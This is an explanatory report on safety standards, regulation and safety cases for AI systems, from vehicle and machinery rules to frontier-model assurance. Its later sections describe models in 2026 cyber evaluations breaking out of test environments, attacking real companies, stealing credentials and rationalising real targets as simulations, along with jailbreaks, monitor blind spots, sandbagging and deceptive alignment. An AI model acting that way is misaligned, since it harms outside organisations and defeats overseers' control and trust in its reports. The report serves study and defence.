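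ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronics. Engineers list what needs protecting, the damage an attacker could do and how feasible each attack is. Injury is one of the kinds of damage they rate, so a crash counts. But an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has not touched the car, so teams might interpret the standard differently. One might treat the detector's output as something to protect and the sticker as a way to corrupt it, while another might consider road signs outside its responsibility. Even if a team records the attack, the usual remedies, such as encryption and digital signatures, do not work against a sticker, so the detector's developers would have to supply the remedy.

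ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a newer document for those developers. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to Wolny and colleagues, it makes the safety case a central product and describes properties of AI systems that could support one. Resistance to stickers could be such a property. The document covers errors and insufficiencies in AI components but leaves a security team's analysis of attackers to other standards.

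UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to covering everything. It requires a safety case for the whole product, and Wolny and colleagues note that the case can incorporate compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An assessor could reasonably object to a case that had no claim about altered signs. UL 4600 also calls for a security plan, but it is not a security standard and does not specify how strong the protection must be.

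The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to set up communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff, but it does not assign responsibility for the sticker. PAS 11281, the British code of practice behind the seven-step assessment, is meant to connect security with safety in vehicles, but it is voluntary. A carmaker could solve this itself by including the sticker in both its ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 analyses and making one person responsible for it. The safety analysis would show what happens when the car misses the sign, and the security analysis would show how hard it is to make the car miss it.

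None of these documents is a law. The binding rule in Europe is UN Regulation No. 155, which requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity before it can get a vehicle approved. In the EU, the regulation has covered new cars generally since July 2024. Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply, so the uncertainty about stickers applies to the regulation too. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency's advice on cybersecurity is voluntary.

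### Industrial software and the new IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels that machinery engineers use, is about to change. Its second edition dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

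The new edition requires engineers to consider attacks in the hazard analysis, but requires little else on security. An earlier draft, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" when they look for hazards, but does not cover the precautions that would keep unauthorised people from interfering with safety. It refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series on industrial cybersecurity, for those precautions, and to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordinating safety and security work.

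In the chemical plant with the AI agent, the team would have to record the risk that a contractor could plant a false log entry, then consult another standard to find out how to protect the log. The draft calls protective measures "essential" once a security assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable risk, so a company could not record the risk in its hazard log and do nothing more. But two companies could follow the draft and choose protections of very different strength.

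For AI, the draft sorts software into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety methods are enough, and the standard applies as it stands.
- Class II: existing methods are not enough, but engineers can supplement them. The standard applies together with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough. The draft lets engineers apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software, but gives them no route for the software itself.

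The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as a camera that stops a saw when it sees a hand; conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, such as a light barrier around a robot; and the use of AI to develop safety functions.

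TS 22440 is its successor. The first part contains requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The third part gives worked examples, and comments on a committee draft of it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A company with class II software needs both TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508, so a delay to either would delay the company.

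BSI says the scope of the third part includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". This is much weaker than a requirement to analyse data poisoning or adversarial inputs. The working group combines experts from the international committees on AI and on functional safety. Neither is a security committee, which may help explain the modest wording.

Machinery makers also have less practice than carmakers in arguing that a system is safe. Wolny and colleagues found that safety cases are rare in the machinery industry and that neither IEC 61508 nor TS 22440 provides for them. They still recommend safety cases but concede that the empirical evidence for their value is weak.

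### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further than any of these standards in treating accidents and attacks together, and it is binding. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

A circular saw might use a camera and a neural network to stop the blade when a hand comes too close. Its manufacturer must assess the risks over the saw's whole life. If the saw's behaviour will keep changing after sale, which the regulation calls "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour, the assessment must include the hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from that change. Such a saw must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and somebody must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the saw nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

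The same annex requires the control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation, where this is appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the saw needs to comply with the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The saw must record interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years, so the record should show if somebody replaced the hand detector with an older model.

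The manufacturer is therefore responsible for considering learned behaviour and attacks together, and cannot leave either to a different set of rules. The wording still gives it a lot of discretion. A factory worker's patterned glove might fool the detector by chance, and the manufacturer should plainly test for that. It is less clear whether someone designing such a glove on purpose is reasonably foreseeable.

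Safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Wolny and colleagues read "self-evolving" as covering only systems that continue to learn in use, so a detector that stops learning before sale would fall outside it. On this reading, the explicit rules on machine learning would not cover the most common kind of machine learning, which includes most of the components AMLAS was designed for. The general safety requirements would still apply to those components, and a device that detects people may still need assessment by a notified body if no harmonised standard covers it.

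The EU's AI Act was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, but the EU changed this in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, machines will therefore be subject to the new rules on corruption and malicious attempts, but not yet to the full requirements for AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the regulation yet, although its essential requirements apply without them.

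### Medical devices

American law has strict requirements for the cybersecurity of medical devices but few for learned behaviour. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of software components and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities discovered after sale. They must also maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and supply patches. These duties have applied since March 2023.

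The FDA's guidance explains how a company can meet the legal requirements, but the company may use other methods that satisfy the law. The agency recommends managing security risks in a separate process from safety risks. As under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness rather than how likely an attack is. If a security risk could hurt a patient, they pass it to the safety process. This resembles SSAF, with the manufacturer responsible for the links between the two processes.

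In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies describe how their AI models could fail and how they would monitor them in use. It listed data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model among the threats to consider. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a model, which lets the company retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application. This makes it easier to correct a model that has become less accurate. But someone who poisoned the retraining data could get a harmful change into hospitals under the approved plan, so the plan needs checks on where the data came from.

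The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply the same rules to AI that diagnoses or treats patients as to other medical software, with no separate requirements for learned behaviour. For learned behaviour, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has relied on guidance. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten voluntary principles for machine learning in medical devices, and these include good security practice.

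In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of health software to write a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the hospital that installs the software to write another. The NHS assesses technical security separately when it buys digital products. A hospital could therefore receive a clinical safety case and a satisfactory security report for a cancer-detection tool even though nobody had asked what would happen if an intruder altered the scans.

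### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in many industries, answers all three questions in principle. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The cybersecurity requirement covers attempts to change how the system behaves, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The company that provides the system is responsible for meeting these requirements and must run a risk management process throughout the system's life.

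The Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by intent, as Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security. This does less harm than in the road vehicle standards, because one company has to satisfy both parts of the same article. It could still cause trouble in the supporting standards, because the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, as Wolny and colleagues describe it, lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects. If different groups write the two standards, they will have to agree on which one covers cases such as a sticker on a road sign.

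The standards are late, and the law is now late because of them. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, citing delays to the standards and to the national authorities that are supposed to enforce them. The current timetable is as follows:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components of the electricity supply |
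| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices; AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first two AI Act dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to some dangerous products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. The legislators expect the laws for each industry to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Article 15 will therefore not cover the stop sign detector, which would seem an obvious case for it, until the EU changes its rules for vehicles.

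For other products, much depends on what counts as a safety component. The July 2026 amendment includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. It excludes AI that only improves things like convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would be dangerous. A company might leave an efficiency tool unregulated because it decides the tool could not plausibly cause danger by accident, even though an attacker who controlled the tool could make it produce a dangerous output. The Act's preamble also says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An AI system that monitors a waterworks for intruders would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if an undetected intruder could poison the water supply.

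A company may be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The European Union has written this route into the AI Act to make it more visible. The route works only to the extent that the company's formal declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the Article 15 requirements. Proof that a product encrypts its data and installs patches should not be enough if a sticker on an object can cause the product's AI model to misidentify that object.

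### Advice from governments

Security agencies have offered advice where laws are missing or late. The most relevant to physical safety is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and power stations. Unlike most writing on AI, the document uses "safety" only in the engineer's sense.

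The agencies warn that attackers could manipulate an AI system to bypass safety measures. They think operators should almost certainly not let large language models make safety decisions, and should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They prefer that operators send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent access to the network. In the chemical plant, the agent would then recommend a change to the cooling and the operator would make it. A planted log entry could still lead the agent to give bad advice, but the operator would have to accept that advice before any valve was adjusted.

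CISA gives operators the job of connecting safety and security. It says they should add AI failures to their existing safety procedures, include attacks on the AI in their incident response plans, and be able to return to conventional or manual control. This is sensible because only the operator knows the whole plant. But it also puts much of the burden on the party that knows least about how the model works, so the agencies urge operators to demand information from suppliers.

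They also advise operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 1% of 10,000 generators are about to fail, and a model flags 95% of those and 5% of the healthy ones. It will flag 95 failing generators and 495 healthy ones. Only about one alarm in six will be real, so staff may well start to ignore the alarms.

The document's example shows how easily an assessment can miss a hazard. In a fictional plan to use AI to predict generator failures, the only risk listed under that heading is that workers might replace equipment too early. The list omits the risk that a generator fails because the model missed the warning signs or because somebody altered the sensor data. All of the advice is voluntary, and the agencies note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

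The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is also voluntary. The government intended its 13 principles as the basis for an international standard, which the European standards body ETSI has since published as TS 104 223. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, applies the Code to chatbots, fraud detection and two kinds of language model developer. The guide covers poisoned data and inputs that fool a model, but none of its four scenarios has an AI system controlling a machine. It also treats misuse as out of scope, though it notes that some of the same controls would reduce it. A company that follows the Code could still need a separate hazard analysis to find out whom its model could hurt.

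### Conflicts and gaps

| Rules | Learned behaviour | Attacks | Who connects them | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, in the last two | Mostly left to others | The carmaker, by making its teams communicate | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 | Not specifically | Yes, on the vehicle | The carmaker, by rating injury as damage | The regulation binds, the standard does not |
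| UL 4600 | Yes | Through a security plan | The author of the safety case | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Yes, with TS 22440 for class II | In the hazard analysis | The company, with the help of outside guidance | Voluntary, not yet published |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, explicitly if self-evolving | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | The manufacturer | Binding from January 2027 |
| US medical devices | Mainly in guidance | Yes, for connected devices | The manufacturer | Security duties bind, guidance does not |
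| UK medical devices | Under general rules | Mainly in guidance | Nobody in particular | General rules bind |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | The provider | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CISA's principles | Yes | Yes | The operator | Voluntary |

Some of these rules create conflicting incentives. Under the AI Act, a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. But a system that never changes becomes easier to attack as attackers learn more. Retraining a detector to resist a newly published sticker pattern might count as a significant change. A company that fixed the weakness would then face more obligations than a competitor that did not, unless another law required the fix.

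The Machinery Regulation contains a smaller conflict. It requires machines to be able to report at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software they need to operate safely. This information helps a maintenance engineer find machines that still need a patch, but it could also help an attacker who obtained it to find them. A manufacturer can limit who sees the report, but only if it notices that a safety requirement has created a security problem.

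The binding rules also leave the attacker largely undefined. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable" allow a law to cover products as different as toys and steel presses, but a manufacturer cannot tell from them whether to prepare for an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. What is foreseeable can also change in a day, when somebody publishes an attack. Harmonised standards could supply the missing detail by requiring each manufacturer to state a design-basis threat (the attacker its product must be designed to withstand) and have an assessor approve it.

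Even that would not show that a product meeting every requirement is safe. Wolny and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why its requirements are sufficient. A committee that lists requirements can forget one, just as a hazard analysis team can forget a hazard. They suggest that manufacturers use a safety case to connect the requirements to the claim that the product is safe, which would at least give an assessor an argument to check for missing requirements.

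## Do these methods carry over to general-purpose AI models?

Engineers cannot analyse a system's hazards until they know where people will use it, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know this during training. The same language model might check drug doses for a nurse, write code for a bank and adjust the cooling in a chemical plant. A wrong number would create a different hazard in each place.

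Aviation regulators avoid this problem by never approving software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By the same logic, the company that builds the nurse's application should analyse its hazards, and the model's developer should find out which general claims about the model would help that company most.

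This division of work leaves out harms that involve no application builder, such as a customer using an ordinary chatbot to plan a cyberattack. AI companies have mostly dealt with these by choosing a few catastrophes and arguing that their models will not cause them. Bloomfield and Rushby find this approach plausible but object that the Seoul Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024, do not justify choosing these catastrophes. They would also study a range of everyday uses, because small harms add up. If a model gave a billion answers a day and one in a million did somebody minor harm, it would harm a thousand people a day.

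### How AI researchers adapted the safety case

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers of advanced AI should write safety cases. They limited these to catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and described four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if somebody wanted it to.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this.
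- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

Once a model becomes too capable for an inability argument, its developer has to use one of the other arguments. These are harder to support, because testers can more easily observe a model failing at a task than establish how it will behave in every future situation.

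Marie Buhl and colleagues published a similar proposal later that year that covered a broader range of hazards, including help with making weapons. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, also started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since helped write templates and sketches for several kinds of argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks.

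### One argument from claim to evidence

One of these templates, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, is for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out or assist dangerous cyberattacks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the template centers on tests of the model's abilities because nobody can work out those abilities from the model's design.

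An invented example shows how such an argument works:

1. Claim: the model does not enable an amateur to cut off a town's water supply through a cyberattack.
2. Threat model: the amateur can use common software and has a month to spare, but has no training in hacking.
3. Breakdown: the attacker has to get into the water company's office network, cross from there to the network that controls the pumps, and send the pumps harmful commands. The attack needs all three steps, so the developer only has to show that neither the model nor the amateur can do one of them. It chooses the crossing.
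4. Test: engineers build an imitation of the two networks and hide a piece of text, called a flag, on the control side. They ask the model to retrieve it. Security experts call this a capture-the-flag exercise.
5. Evidence: the model fails in all 100 attempts.
6. Argument: the imitation is at least as easy to cross as a real company's network, and the testers gave the model as much help as the amateur could. A model that fails the test would therefore fail in a real attack.

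By the 3/*n* rule, 100 failures with no successes show with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds in fewer than about 3% of attempts. If the true rate were 3%, an amateur who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 10,000 failures with no successes, the same calculation would give the amateur at most about a 3% chance.

The sixth step could also fail. A real company might have a weak password, which would make its network easier to cross than the imitation. Someone might later write a program that lets the model plan better, or the model might have failed on purpose.

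Bloomfield and Rushby describe a much stronger kind of inability argument. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. A developer would like to make a similar argument about its model but has only test results as evidence.

Developers of the strongest models can no longer use the inability argument for hacking, because several of these models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026. The developers now have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse.

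### Three security premises

The argument from safeguards depends on security in at least three ways:

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Nobody else has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | A thief copies them and runs the model without safeguards |
| Users cannot get past the safeguards | Somebody finds a jailbreak that works |
| A model that runs without safeguards during testing cannot reach real systems | Somebody leaves a connection open, or the model finds a way out |

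These are premises of the safety claim even if the only concern is harm to the public. If someone steals the weights, tests of the developer's safeguards give no evidence about what the stolen copy will do.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The effort is substantial, but a safety case would also have to state which attackers the defences should stop and give evidence that they do.

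Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports on a goal for resistance to misuse that the company set in February 2026. It wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests. The method had to at least match the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

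This is evidence about the testers more than about the classifiers. A strong tester who finds many jailbreaks shows that the classifiers are weak. If the same tester found no more after the developer fixed the classifiers, that would be good evidence that they were robust, at least against attackers of similar ability. But Anthropic is eventually concerned about state-sponsored teams, who may be more capable than everyone in the bounty programme.

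### Tests that reached the real internet

The third premise failed repeatedly in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The search had missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

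| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
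| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

All four models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed.

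The assumption of isolation failed. Anthropic acknowledges that testing a model without safeguards is safe only if the test environment contains it. This safety argument has a single premise, which no one had adequately checked before the tests began. Anthropic concluded in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A HAZOP team applying the guideword "more" to the network connection would have asked what could happen if the model had more access than intended.

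The false statement in the instructions made matters worse because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as pretend ones. Anthropic now asks its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. Partners should also check the isolation before every evaluation, state which targets are in scope, and run a monitor that ends any test in which the model goes out of bounds. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another way.

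A second assumption, that a model would stop if it found itself on the real internet, might have limited the damage had it held. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

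Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was not a simulation led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued attacking in most of its reruns.

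The researchers also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models may be safer, but it is hard to know from simulations how they would behave in a real system.

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably blocked this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor shared a source of information with the model it was checking, as a guard in a self-driving car does when it uses the same camera as the planner.

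OpenAI's incident shows that isolating the test environment is not always enough, because the models found a flaw in it. A team that tests such models has to include the model itself in its design-basis threat and ask whether the environment could withstand an attack from inside. In another incident, which the AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions. That test did not rely on isolation, so its safety depended on the model's behaviour and the testers' ability to intervene.

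### What safety engineers object to

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during its pre-release tests of models. A safety case limited to release would not have covered them, which supports one of the main criticisms made by Feakins and colleagues.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers treat the safety case as a justification for deployment. Clymer and colleagues, for example, apply it to a particular "deployment window". The developer argues that the model is safe because testers have not found it doing anything terrible, and pays little attention to earlier decisions, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have discussed writing a separate safety case for the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues think this would obscure how the stages affect each other. The Institute's researchers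 also imply that arguments about a company's culture are useful only for less capable models, whereas Feakins and colleagues suspect that such arguments matter more as models become more capable.

The cyberattack template is the published case they criticise for resting a claim on evidence without an argument. In the water company example, the missing argument would be the sixth step, which explains why a model that fails on an imitation network would also fail on a real one.

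They also find that AI researchers borrow loosely from safety engineering. One paper suggests turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, although a safety case is meant to fit its argument to the system. It also recommends reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

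These details matter because AI researchers point to the record of safety cases in other industries to justify using them. If the researchers leave out the methods those industries use, that record is no longer a reason to trust the result. Feakins and colleagues are less persuasive when they say that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, who have historically kept safety and security cases apart. Supporters of security-informed safety have argued for years that this separation is a mistake.

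The focus on catastrophes also makes it unclear what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes hazardous only when it could do billions of dollars of damage. By the engineer's definition, the flaw would be a hazard long before then. A developer that looks only for catastrophes may overlook a flaw while its consequences are still small.

### A worked case by the critics

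Feakins and colleagues use a GSN diagram to show the kind of argument they would prefer. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazardous events. One is that the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and evidence supports each control.

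They also explain how a developer might reduce the weapons risk before writing the argument:

1. The model can help with weapons because its training data include relevant material. The dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This does not always work.
3. It adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. This reduces the remaining risk.
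4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left. This includes a side effect of step 2, which is that training on human feedback can make a model flatter its users.

The fourth step is valuable because it makes somebody responsible for the decision, but a developer who reports only test scores can easily leave it out.

The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, such as work on filtering training data and on classifiers that block jailbreaks. Such research can show that a method works in some models, but a real case would need evidence that it worked in the model the company wants to release. The diagram also covers only two of many possible events, and a real case would need branches for others, such as a model attacking outside systems during a test.

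Deceptive alignment is particularly difficult to rule out with evidence, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Even if that result held in ordinary use, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases in a million tasks.

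The usual calculation of risk also works poorly for very severe harms. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This does not fully solve the problem, because no cost is too great to prevent an infinite harm, so somebody still has to give the harm a finite value.

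### Guards for a model that can do anything

Bloomfield and Rushby object mainly to what happens after testers find a problem. In 2024, the company and government frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming and proposed to fix problems by adjusting the model. They compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because safety still depends on the model, which nobody understands. They would use independent guards for general-purpose models too. Classifiers and live monitors now provide some of this protection, but many are learned models themselves.

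A guard that recognises every harmful answer to every possible question is much harder to write than one that keeps a drone in its airspace. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on resilience for general-purpose AI, which means limiting the damage from a failure and recovering from it. They accept that resilience cannot be the main defence against irreversible harm, but they think the same techniques could still provide early warnings if people notice near misses and act on them.

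Bloomfield and Rushby have also criticised Guaranteed Safe AI, a more ambitious proposal. Its supporters want to describe the world mathematically, specify what counts as safe, and verify that the AI system meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby think this covers only three of their eight steps. The proposal does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and important parts.

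### Do new systems need new arguments?

Lee and colleagues argue for changing the traditional method. A conventional safety case assumes that engineers specify what a system should do and then build it, but the developer of a language model discovers much of what the model can do after training, and sometimes after release. If a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may also change it without notice. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer to test the model against.

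They respond with a framework of reusable parts. It classifies claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and offers templates for putting them together. Four patterns deal with recurring problems:

- testing that keeps revealing new abilities
- judging a system when there is no correct answer to compare it with
- keeping the case valid as the model changes
- deciding whether a risk is below an acceptable threshold

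The second pattern uses marginal risk, the difference between the risk from the AI system and the risk from whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues illustrate the framework with a government system that helps to evaluate tenders. The system's owner might argue that it makes no more unfair decisions than officials did before. This claim is testable, but weak if the officials were often unfair. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the systems used as baselines were never formally certified.

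A tender evaluation system also has a known purpose, known users and a known owner. The example can show that the framework helps a company that applies AI to a particular task, but it is a weak test of whether the framework helps the developer of a general-purpose model, who has none of this information.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier models are new and that many mathematical methods will struggle with them. Lee and colleagues build on claims, arguments and evidence, as safety engineers have long done. New systems can require new kinds of evidence, but it is still necessary to explain why that evidence supports the claim.

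Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, raised a more basic doubt in 2025, when he argued that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason. Someone writing a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, while someone writing a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing "paper safety", and that engineers who do the job properly collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply shows that a good safety case can avoid the problem, but not that a company under pressure to release a model would write one.

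### What developers publish and who checks it

Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind because they reveal a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. His favourable view of the 186-page August 2026 report assumes that Anthropic has not silently left out the worst.

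Outside reviewers can test that assumption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on AI systems that automate research and development. The report argued that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk might still have been low.

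In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the August report. METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both reviews show that a written argument is useful, whatever the company calls the document, because reviewers can accept one step and reject another.

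By then METR had unusually good access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have workspace and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Embedded assessors can read that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic also thinks assessors should not own shares in the company they assess.

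This partly addresses the problem of secrecy in safety cases, because an independent assessor sees evidence that the public cannot. But Anthropic can still require redactions. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but cannot judge it for themselves. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

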